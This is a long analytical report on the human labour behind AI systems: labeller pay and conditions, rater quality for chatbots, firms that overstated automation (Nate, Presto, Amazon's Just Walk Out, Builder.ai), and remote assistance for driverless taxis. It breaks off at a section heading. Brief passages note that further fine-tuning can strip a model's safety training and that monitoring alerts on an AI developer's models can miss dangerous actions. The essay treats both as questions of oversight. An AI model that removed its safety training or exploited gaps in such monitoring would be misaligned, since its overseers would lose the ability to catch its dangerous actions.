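RLHF is not a secret. The word "human" is in its name, and the companies advertised it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it uses RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and Google as saying much the same about its chatbot Bard. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper also described the contractors.

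This objection succeeds against the claim that developers conceal the method. It is weaker against premise 3, because naming a method leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review finding that most major RLHF papers give no figures in their methods sections for how often labellers agreed. Such details matter more when a company advertises the method. If it says human feedback made its model safer, it is offering the feedback as evidence, and readers can reasonably ask how good that evidence is.

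Developers can answer that some details of this work have to stay confidential. Labellers who handle violent material may not want their names known. Instructions can reveal a developer's methods to rivals, and a published test soon becomes useless because anyone can train a model to pass it. Older literature supports the first of these worries. Nurses in Iowa helped draw up a catalogue of everything nurses do so that others would recognise their work, and Star and Strauss warn that this visibility can bring surveillance and extra paperwork. Nardi also thinks revealing work can have drawbacks and that invisibility is not bad in itself.

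These are good reasons to withhold names, full instructions and test questions, but not the number of labellers, the languages they worked in, how often they agreed, or whether the people who graded a model had also trained it. None of those facts identifies anyone or reveals test questions. An outside auditor could read the withheld material under a confidentiality agreement, although the public would then have to trust the auditor. Premise 3 is the easiest of the four to settle, because someone only has to list such facts and look for each one in everything a developer has published.

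### Do behavioural tests make the history unnecessary?

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot 10,000 questions about medicines and counts the dangerous answers. The count seems valid regardless of who labelled the training data or how little they earned. A model can behave well or badly whether its training was careful or careless, so it makes sense to test its behaviour directly. Training records can also go out of date. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that further fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training fairly easily. Complete records of the original labellers would then be no guide to how the altered model behaves, but a new test would be.

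This is the best objection to the argument, and it is decisive for some claims. If a program can check the result, such as whether a model broke into a test computer, nobody needs to know who ranked the model's earlier answers.

Many safety tests need judgement, though, and people supply it directly or indirectly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* points out that human feedback also underlies red-teaming, evaluation benchmarks and safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which are programs that sort harmful text from harmless. The tests can therefore miss the same dangers that were missed in training. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 of the chatbot's 10,000 answers are dangerous. The labellers who train it recognise 600 of these and miss 400, because the danger lies in drug interactions they have never heard of. Training removes nine-tenths of the 600 and none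 of the 400, which leaves 460 dangerous answers. Graders with the same gap in their knowledge would recognise only 60 of these, so they would report a fall from 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent when the true fall was from 10 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

A pharmacist among the graders would have caught the problem without knowing anything about the training. The objection holds to that extent, and premise 4 has to be narrowed. An outsider mainly needs to know the history of the test: who graded it, what the graders knew, what instructions they had, and whether they came from the same pool as the labellers. Training history matters less, but it is still useful because no test covers every situation. An outsider who knew that all the labellers worked in English, for example, would know to try the painkiller question in Swahili.

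Two experiments would help show how much of premise 4 is true. In the first, several groups of qualified graders would independently mark the same set of answers. If they all put the model on the same side of the developer's danger threshold, the missing details about the original graders wouldn't matter for that claim. In the second, two teams of auditors would examine the same model, one with the labelling records and one without. If the team with the records found no more faults than the other, developers could fairly say that outsiders don't need the records.

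## Fieldwork, pay data and workers' own accounts

Labelling records rarely leave the companies that hold them, so researchers and journalists have interviewed workers, logged their earnings and occasionally obtained their payslips. Nobody has a register of data workers to sample at random, and almost everyone in these studies volunteered. Cunyan Ma, a student who mapped the links between 13 labelling firms, 141 of their customers and 31 countries, says in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) that most knowledge of data workers comes from "anecdotal reports". Gray and Suri went further than most by adding surveys on four platforms to their interviews. As many women as men answered, and many respondents had been to college, but the surveys could miss people who didn't think of themselves as doing this kind of work.

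### Pay on Mechanical Turk

In 2008 Irani and Six Silberman asked Mechanical Turk workers what a workers' bill of rights should contain, and 35 of the 67 who answered complained that requesters rejected work unfairly or arbitrarily. The two researchers then built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that lets workers rate requesters on pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication, and see one another's ratings beside the tasks on offer. This gave workers some of the information about requesters that Amazon kept to itself. However, the ratings are a poor measure of how common bad treatment is, because workers are more likely to rate a requester when they have a complaint.

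In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) measured pay using logs from a plugin that 2,676 workers had chosen to install because it showed what tasks paid by the hour. The plugin recorded when a worker accepted, submitted or gave up each of 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

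Unpaid time helps to explain the low figure. Workers spent 45,778 hours, almost a third of the time logged, on tasks that they started and then gave up. Some of this may not have been work. Half of the abandoned tasks lasted under 30 seconds but the average was over six minutes, so a small number of very long tasks make up most of the hours, and workers may have left some of these open in a browser tab. Gaps between tasks, which include time spent searching for the next one, took up another 4,600 hours. That is probably too low, because Hara and colleagues counted only gaps of less than a minute, which leaves out longer searches.

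Rejection cost workers the least. Requesters rejected only 0.6 per cent of the tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded, but it recorded outcomes for fewer than a third of tasks. The low rate is hard to reconcile with the complaints that led to Turkopticon, although a rejected worker loses the fee and also ends up with a lower approval rate. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may give up tasks to avoid rejection. If they do this mostly when a question is ambiguous, the requester gets answers from the people most willing to guess.

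Pay also depended on the task. Rating and evaluating, the category closest to today's human feedback, paid a median of $8.94 an hour, while transcription and other content creation paid $1.26. The plugin did not record workers' answers, so even this unusually detailed study could not show whether badly paid tasks produced worse labels.

### Labelling for a safety filter in Kenya

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that workers for Sama in Kenya had labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Perrigo obtained payslips and internal documents, and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers on the project. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI was contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. All four interviewees said the work had scarred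 them mentally.

The workload matters more than the wage for the quality of the filter. Workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70. A labeller would have a little over two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70, and a passage might be a thousand words long. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. In one of the documents, a labeller asks OpenAI's researchers whether an explicit story counted as sexual violence, but no reply appears. These are reasons to wonder about the labels, but they don't show that the filter was bad. Somebody would have to relabel a sample of the passages without time pressure and compare the results to find out.

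Later writing has sometimes applied this figure too broadly. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* puts pay at under $2 an hour for the workers behind AI across Asia, Latin America and Africa. One project in Kenya isn't enough evidence for that, and hourly earnings are hard to determine when workers are paid by the task. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 cents a task.

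Kenyan workers have since formed the Data Labelers Association, which had 800 members when AFP interviewed its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi. He described zooming in on the wounds of murder victims to outline them. AFP also reports that Scale AI's platform Remotasks pays about one US cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or beat the minimum wage wherever it operates, that it warns workers about disturbing topics, and that they can stop a task at any time. Payment records for a large group of workers would settle the disagreement over pay.

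Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, has written about his experience for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame and then worked a second job, exchanging sexual messages with people on behalf of AI chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. A personal account like this describes a job in more detail than a questionnaire is likely to capture, but it can't establish how many other people do the same work.

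GIZ has a broader scope but gives less detail on individuals. Its findings come from published research and from consultations with organisers, researchers and journalists about South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It reports that many workers have no written terms of employment, and that software monitors their keystrokes and errors in real time. Because these findings do not come from a sample of workers, they cannot be used to estimate what share of workers face these conditions.

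### A survey in the United States

The most detailed recent figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the campaign group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. The two groups surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for it.

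Several answers bear on the quality of the work:

- Sixty-nine per cent had to meet average times for their tasks. More than half of this group said that the times were often too short to do a task accurately.
- Only 14 per cent thought their employer had made it completely clear how they would be judged.
- Thirty-one per cent had been through a suspension, usually without pay.
- Forty-six per cent said that several times a week or more they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The report's summary gives 87 per cent and says "regularly", but this counts everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37 per cent who said "sometimes".

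TechEquity and AWU-CWA recruited people for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* through social media and workers' networks. The questionnaire's introduction told them that one goal was to support organisations that build "worker power". People with a grievance had more reason to take part. In a press release, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) concluded that poor conditions are "widespread" in American data work, but responses from 160 volunteers cannot establish that. The survey is better evidence that these problems exist at many firms, since respondents named 28 employers.

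### Deadlines

The story of Katya, the writer at Mercor, first appeared in English in Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms. Nearly all reported that demands grew, deadlines shortened and pay fell as a Mercor project went on.

Dzieza traces this to the way AI developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, say, and pays an intermediary to recruit chemists. They produce one batch, and the work stops while the developer tests its effect on the model. The developer then asks for something slightly different, which takes longer. The price the intermediary quoted no longer covers the work, so the intermediary either cuts pay or tells people to hurry. A deadline set this way is based on that price and may have little to do with how long a careful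 judgement takes.

Intermediaries are often in a weak position to refuse their clients' terms. Silva's 2026 study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, identified at least 30 that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva worked from press reports, union statements and company publications, so the study provides little evidence about the wording of contracts. But it does show that suppliers can depend heavily on a single client, which sometimes provides up to 48 per cent of their revenue. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, about a year after raters on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing doesn't prove that the pay rise was the reason.

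Workers respond to deadlines in different ways. When Chris, a former reality television writer, ran out of time at Mercor, he switched off the software that tracked his hours and kept working unpaid. His answers may have been as careful as ever. A retail expert had to write questions that an AI model would get wrong, and her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help, then had another chatbot make the result sound human. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. A buyer could not easily have told her work from Chris's. His unrecorded hours could also lead managers to think the shorter deadline was realistic when they set the next one.

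Some platforms pay nothing for a task that runs over. A former worker at Outlier, another Scale AI platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a red-teaming project that paid nothing to anyone who hadn't got the model to misbehave within two hours. This encourages people to try attacks they already expect to succeed rather than difficult ones that might reveal something new. If failed attempts also expire without leaving a record, nobody can work out how often the model resisted. That would make the model look weaker than it is, so bad working conditions don't always make a model look safer.

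Mercor spokeswoman Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. This reasonably answers complaints about job insecurity, but it doesn't address the shrinking deadlines.

### Unclear instructions

Unlike InstructGPT's labellers, workers in newer projects often say they have nobody to ask for guidance. Chris says that when his colleagues at Mercor asked for it, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". In November 2025 Mercor shut down a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. The company had deleted the support channels, and workers could no longer message one another. Some didn't know whether to repeat assessments they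 had already passed.

A rater in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the target was 97 per cent accuracy, although the written guidance did not cover the range of answers that came up each day. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75 per cent of unusable work, and described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession. These revisions matter because two labellers who followed different versions could disagree without either making a mistake. Anyone who later combined their labels would need to know which version each had used.

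Reviewers can also punish a correct answer. A business expert at Outlier said a reviewer with no business background had marked down the expert's work. Managers discouraged the expert from appealing and suggested doing more tasks to raise the average. A worker treated this way may learn to give the answer the reviewer expects. Labellers would then agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

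### The people who rate Gemini

Some of the most specific complaints concern Google's Gemini models. Many of the models' raters work for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, or for its subcontractors. The Nation (2025) describes a rater with a background in education who graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted instructions for training Google's products. Subcontracted raters earned around two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

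In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the rules for these raters. Previously, they could skip a question if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer. The new guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. Raters said they sometimes had to assess answers on subjects such as rare diseases. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that the change could make the system less accurate.

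Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. This is more reassuring about training than about testing. If a rater with no medical knowledge approves a dangerous answer about a rare disease, the mistake becomes part of Google's measurement of its own system. The note could prevent this if somebody reads it and discounts the rating.

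Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, described another shortcut in an interview with the media organisation More Perfect Union. He said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because an hour of independent research took too long. A rater who checks Gemini's answers by asking Gemini will tend to approve its mistakes. It is unclear from Lauzon's account how many raters did this or what happened to their ratings.

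Raters can also wrongly dismiss a claim as false. A rater in Arkansas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about an answer that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The rater called the advice "completely false", but a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology concluded, based on one good trial, that ginkgo extract probably helps. The model may have overstated the evidence, and the rater was right to worry about people treating themselves, but marking the claim as simply false would have been a mistake that a neurologist might have caught.

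### Secrecy

Workers usually need permission to talk about their work. One Mercor agreement allows them to describe their job only in general terms, such as "providing expertise" in some field to a leading AI developer. If they discover who the client is, they are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Dzieza found workers so anxious about this that they disguised even project code names in public forums, calling "Raven" "Poe". Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) also mentions "hefty" non-disclosure agreements at Mercor.

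Matthew McMullen, an executive who has been in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that secrecy holds down workers' pay, because people who can't prove what they have done can't charge more for their experience. GIZ writes that non-disclosure agreements also routinely keep workers from reporting harm or seeking a remedy, and Asia's association in Kenya is campaigning against them. Silva notes that when Amazon screens data-labelling firms for its cloud marketplace, it checks whether their employees have signed such agreements, but found no indication that it checks their working conditions.

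Many workers, like Katya, never learn which product their work goes into. Ernest, a former tutor in Dzieza's account, listened to recorded conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person spoke. He assumed this would help a chatbot talk naturally, but he didn't know. Gemini raters know whose model they are working on, which is probably one reason there is much more testimony about Google than about its competitors. But speaking up can be risky. Silva cites press reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic had fired Gemini workers after they raised concerns about pay and conditions.

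The intermediaries may not know much more. A senior employee at one of them told Dzieza that AI developers "want to keep us in the dark", so the firm does the same to its workers. Some information leaks out. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used internal documents and real prompts to show that people read ChatGPT users' conversations, some of them highly personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Leaked documents can confirm that a project exists without depending on anyone's memory or goodwill, but outsiders can't choose which projects leak.

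### Workers who value the job

Many people like this work or are glad to have it. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Mercor contractors told Advisor Perspectives that the pay was excellent. Many respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, which matters a good deal in a group where 34 per cent reported a disability. One respondent had moved to online work after catching Covid three times while working on a campus.

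Pay varies so much that no single study can describe a typical data worker. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's analysis of advertisements, found that on 4 December 2026 the best-paying platform offered Americans $300 an hour for work in law, medicine or finance, and the worst-paying one $24. These are advertised rates, and people who wait days between tasks will earn less. How much that matters depends on their other income. In a study of people who worked on several platforms, summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, about 60 per cent did microwork alongside other work, though the researchers did not aim for a representative sample.

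Well-paid workers also had the problems with deadlines and secrecy, and some of the workers who praised the job most complained about quality. One GlobalLogic worker spent a year learning to judge an AI model's answers for accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed it. Then her managers changed her tasks without warning. She now does something different each day and uses little of what she learned.

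## Court filings, regulators and press investigations: products sold as automatic

Data workers seldom see what their client tells investors, who in turn seldom meet the workers. Regulators and prosecutors can obtain both the sales pitch and the internal messages, so their files are the best evidence of false claims about automation. Two American cases, over the shopping app Nate and the restaurant supplier Presto Automation, have produced such files. The evidence on Amazon's Just Walk Out shops and the software company Builder.ai comes mostly from journalists, and the accounts that spread online went well beyond that evidence.

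### Nate

Nate's app, released to the public in July 2020, offered to handle the checkout on any shopping site. A user tapped "buy" on a pair of trainers, and AI would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and pay. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a parallel civil case.

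The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) describes in unusual detail how investors tried to check a claim about automation. In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved. He answered that, looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming users who represented the whole world, success ranged from 93 to 97 per cent. For the sites Nate's customers used most, he put it above 99 per cent. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time. Saniger's lawyers may point to the conditions in his answer, but an investor would hardly have guessed from it that the automation rate was, as alleged, near zero.

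The same employee had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff could rush those orders through by hand. The trial purchase therefore could not show that the app was automated, because a person could have completed the order just as well as software. Timing the order would have been more informative, since Saniger had told another fund that an average order took ten seconds and manual orders took much longer. Placing several hundred simultaneous orders from unknown accounts would have been an even better test.

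Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard of automation rates and called the figures a trade secret, so most of Nate's employees couldn't have corrected the investors. In June 2021 an employee on the automation team messaged him that the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a $34 million funding round and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

From the autumn of 2021, according to the SEC, the rate rose above zero as simple bots completed a significant portion of orders, but only on sites that engineers had prepared them for. Saniger had dismissed such bots in his pitch to investors, saying they crashed whenever a shop changed its site. The technology news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, and the company closed in January 2023. Investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

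These remain allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement (*The First Real Test*, 2026). As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had set a conference for 5 November.

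### Presto

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and the software then read a confirmation back to the customer. The software could not complete any order without a worker. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70 per cent of orders.

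Presto nevertheless told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so orders entered by workers in Manila would not have lowered the rates.

Executives knew the wording was a problem. One warned in January 2023 that Presto was quoting 95 per cent to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". The company kept using similar language in public. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* quotes its claim in August 2023 that the system took over 95 per cent of orders "without any human intervention". A financial analyst who followed Presto misunderstood the rates until the company published a correction in November. When Presto finally gave an average for its own technology in December,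 it was 85 per cent, even by the narrow definition.

The SEC also objected that Presto had not disclosed its reliance on another company's technology. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from Hi Auto, but Presto's filings called it "our technology". Presto also passed on Hi Auto's performance figures without checking them independently. An AI developer that buys both its labels and its test grades from a vendor could end up in much the same position.

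Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, calls the settlement "non-monetary". The SEC said it had considered the company's financial condition. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares. The main anti-fraud provision the SEC applied requires only negligence, so the order is good evidence that the statements were misleading but does not establish that Presto meant to deceive.

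### Just Walk Out

In a shop with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave. Cameras and sensors track who took which item, and customers are sent a receipt afterwards. The Information reported in May 2023 that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on the system in mid-2022. They labelled images and video to train the software and double-checked some transactions.

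Hardly anyone noticed the report until April 2024, when Amazon announced it was removing the system from 30 American grocery shops. Social media users then turned it into a story about workers in India watching shoppers live. In *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, written for The Information itself, Wayt (2024) treats the episode as an example of online media distorting a story.

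*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which draws on The Information's report, gives the most quoted figure as about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. This doesn't necessarily mean that people reviewed 70 per cent of purchases, because one family's weekly shop might need several reviews while ten people buying a sandwich each might need none. The figure could also combine reviews that helped produce a receipt with labelling done afterwards to train the software.

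In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said that 700 sounded high and was probably a combination. He acknowledged that staff had labelled a "significant portion" of early transactions in the larger shops, but said they did this afterwards, to find gaps in the software. People also checked a small share of transactions before the customer got a receipt, mainly those where the software's confidence was low or close to the threshold. Kumar declined to say what share.

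Amazon's published denial, that "Associates don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", is consistent with this and does not rule out staff checking a recording before a receipt went out. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) describes workers in India as backup reviewers for problem transactions. Both sides agree that people labelled videos and checked some purchases, but they disagree about how many purchases were checked. Amazon has the records that would settle this.

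Kumar also gave a good reason for using people, which is that a system can't audit its own output. If nobody checked a shop's receipts, its rate of human review would be lower, but it might overcharge more customers.

In January 2026 Amazon decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops. Fortune (2026) reports that the technology had not been enough to save the 14 Go shops, though Amazon was selling it as a service to others. Amazon says more than 360 outside locations use it, up from about 140 in April 2024. So many stadiums and airports would be unlikely to buy a system that was merely a front for people watching video, but these sales don't show the current rate of human review.

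### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company formerly called Engineer.ai, sold custom-made apps. Customers described what they wanted to a software assistant called Natasha, and human developers did much of the building. The Wall Street Journal, citing documents and current and former staff, reported in August 2019 that the company had exaggerated how much AI it used. The company called its method "human-assisted AI" and did not deny employing developers, so the dispute was over how much the software contributed.

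Builder.ai became insolvent in May 2025. A lender had seized most of its cash, and the press reported that the company had cut its revenue figures to roughly a quarter of its earlier forecast. These financial and accounting problems do not show that people were pretending to be software.

Orosz (2025), in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, spoke to several engineers who had worked at the company and concluded that it had not used 700 engineers in India to pose as its AI. That story had soon taken over from a less colourful explanation, and his newsletter on the software industry, The Pragmatic Engineer, found versions of it in Mashable, MSN and India's Business Standard. He also thought that having hundreds of developers simulate an AI would have been silly in 2024. By then a company could buy access to a language model that wrote code in seconds, faster than any team of people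 could.

Former employees may want to protect their own reputations, but their accounts are better evidence of how the product worked than a repeated headline. They can't rule out exaggeration in the company's marketing, so the 2019 report of it still stands, but that is a much weaker accusation than the one that went viral.

### The cases side by side

| Product | What the company claimed | What people did | Strength of the evidence | Outcome |
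|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | AI completes purchases without human intervention; 93 to 97 per cent success | Contractors placed virtually all orders by hand until bots took over some in late 2021 | Alleged by prosecutors and the SEC; the founder denies the charges | Company closed in January 2023; criminal case still in its pretrial stage in June 2026 |
| Presto Voice | No human order taking; over 95 per cent "non-intervention" | Remote workers entered every order in the first version, about 70 per cent in the pilot | Findings in an SEC order, neither admitted nor denied | Cease-and-desist order in January 2025, no fine; shares off Nasdaq |
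| Just Walk Out | Software produces receipts automatically | Staff labelled video and checked some transactions | Roles acknowledged by Amazon; the number of reviews disputed | Amazon's Go and Fresh closures announced in January 2026; system in use at over 360 other locations |
| Builder.ai | AI assistant and human developers build apps | Developers wrote code | 2019 press report of exaggeration; the "700 engineers" story contested by former staff | Insolvent since May 2025 |

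Only Nate and Presto come close to what this report calls a false claim, and only Presto's case has ended in an official finding. The authorities took up both cases as possible frauds on investors. A private company that misled its customers about automation, but not its investors, would have been less likely to appear in court or regulatory records.

The table covers four well-known cases from an industry of many thousands of companies, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Companies that describe their staff honestly don't cause scandals, and companies that successfully hide their workers don't appear in the record either. To estimate a rate, someone would have to inspect how a random sample of products sold as automatic actually worked.

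### Remote help for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless taxis usually have staff elsewhere who can help the cars. In remote assistance, a person gives the car's software information or advice, and the software continues to drive. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. Developers insist on the distinction because remote driving depends on a fast, unbroken connection, while a car that is only waiting for advice can stop.

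The subject became controversial in November 2023, when the New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles in Cruise's driverless service and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the operation. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, had just halted the service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco and California suspended its permits.

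Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that cars received remote assistance only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The company told CNBC that a car requested help every four to five miles, that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars, and that staff answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds.

The two accounts largely agree. If a car averages 12 miles an hour in city traffic, it covers five miles in 25 minutes, and 2 to 4 per cent of that time is 30 to 60 seconds. One request of that length every five miles fits both accounts, but the car sounds far more dependent on human help when the figure is given as "every five miles" than as "2 per cent of the time".

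Cruise and the newspaper disagreed about what counted as an intervention. Vogt said that the software often sent requests for help before it was certain to need any, and that it resolved many of them before a person had looked. The staffing figures also counted different people. For every 100 cars, the newspaper's ratio implies 150 operations workers, and Cruise's implies five to seven assistants on duty. Both could be correct, since an operations workforce includes several shifts and people with other jobs.

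Cruise lost its California permits because of the accident and what the company had told officials about it, not because of its remote staff. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that now runs the largest American robotaxi service, published an account of its remote staff in May 2024, comparing them to a friend the car can phone. If cones block part of a street, for example, the software can send them a question along with the view from the car's cameras. An assistant may answer, mark a lane as closed or propose a path. The software takes this input into account but can reject it, and Waymo says the software stays in control of the car throughout.

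That account left out where the assistants were. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Senator Ed Markey that some of them worked in the Philippines. Markey objected that this raised safety and security concerns. In a letter later that month, Waymo said that about 70 assistants worldwide, roughly half of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. It said the typical one-way delay in the connection was about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad.

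Markey also sent questions to six other developers of driverless vehicles. When he published the results in the spring, none of the seven had disclosed how often its vehicles needed help. Tesla did disclose that its staff could drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort. Waymo had revealed its staffing and its delay, but not its rate. Cruise had disclosed all three under pressure from a newspaper report.

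### Why the rate, the delay and the staffing ratio matter

A fleet's crash record measures the software and the remote staff together. Waymo publishes statistics showing fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have. These are good evidence about the service as it runs today, but weaker evidence about how safe the same software would be with half as many remote staff. To judge that, an outsider needs to know how often the staff help and what would have happened without them.

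A low rate of requests for help isn't necessarily safer. Software that never asked for help would score zero, even when it was confidently wrong. The rate is more informative alongside counts of how often the software should have asked but didn't, and how often staff gave wrong answers. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a human assistant whether the bus's warning signals were active. According to federal crash investigators, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. In a log that recorded only how many requests staff had answered, this one would have counted as a success.

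Delay determines which dangers a remote worker can help with. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 11 feet during a 250-millisecond delay and 132 feet in the three seconds that Cruise allowed for an answer. Remote staff can't react in time to stop a car from hitting a child who runs into the road. The software has to handle that alone, so a safety assessment shouldn't count remote staff as protection against it. If the car has already stopped, the tenth-of-a-second difference in delay between Arizona and Manila hardly matters. Workers' training and knowledge of American roads seem more important than their distance from the car.

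Besides the connection, the delay depends on whether someone is free to answer, which depends on the staffing ratio. Waymo's figures imply one assistant for about 43 cars. If the whole fleet were driving and each assistant helped one car at a time, cars could receive help for at most 2.3 per cent of their driving time, or 1.4 minutes per car per hour. With half the fleet parked, that limit would double. The ratio therefore limits the rate that Waymo withheld, but it doesn't show whether assistants handle many short requests or a few long ones.

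By the same reasoning, Cruise's assistants would have been busy for between 30 and 80 per cent of their time. At the top of that range they would have had little spare time, and an average doesn't show how they would cope when many cars need help at once. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the software sometimes asked a person to confirm. The requests arrived together, staff fell behind, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A safety assessment based on an ordinary day would have missed this, because the requests had a common cause.

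### Live help and earlier labelling

Remote assistants work while the car is on the road, and some of Waymo's cars would soon be stuck if every assistant stopped working. The people who ranked a chatbot's answers finished their work before anyone used it, so users never wait for them and a sudden rush of users can't overwhelm them. The chatbot would keep answering as before even if they all left.

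On a closed track, an auditor could disconnect the remote staff and see which situations the cars could no longer handle. This test wouldn't work on a finished chatbot, because training has already built the labellers' judgements into the model. To see the labellers' effect, the developer would have to train another version with different labels and compare the two.

A driverless taxi company's remote staff most closely resemble the people who respond to alerts from an AI developer's monitoring software, such as those OpenAI describes for its internal use of GPT-6 Astra. The questions about driverless cars apply to these people too. If a developer counts them as a safeguard, its safety assessment should state how many alerts each person handles, how many dangerous actions produce no alert, and how long the model can keep working before someone checks it.

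## Counts and close readings: what AI developers publish about human labour

Senator Markey learned about the remote staff of driverless taxis by questioning the companies, but someone who wants to know about the people behind a chatbot usually has only what its developer chose to publish. Two large studies have scored these publications, and together they cover most of the well-known developers.

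### A count of 186 release reports

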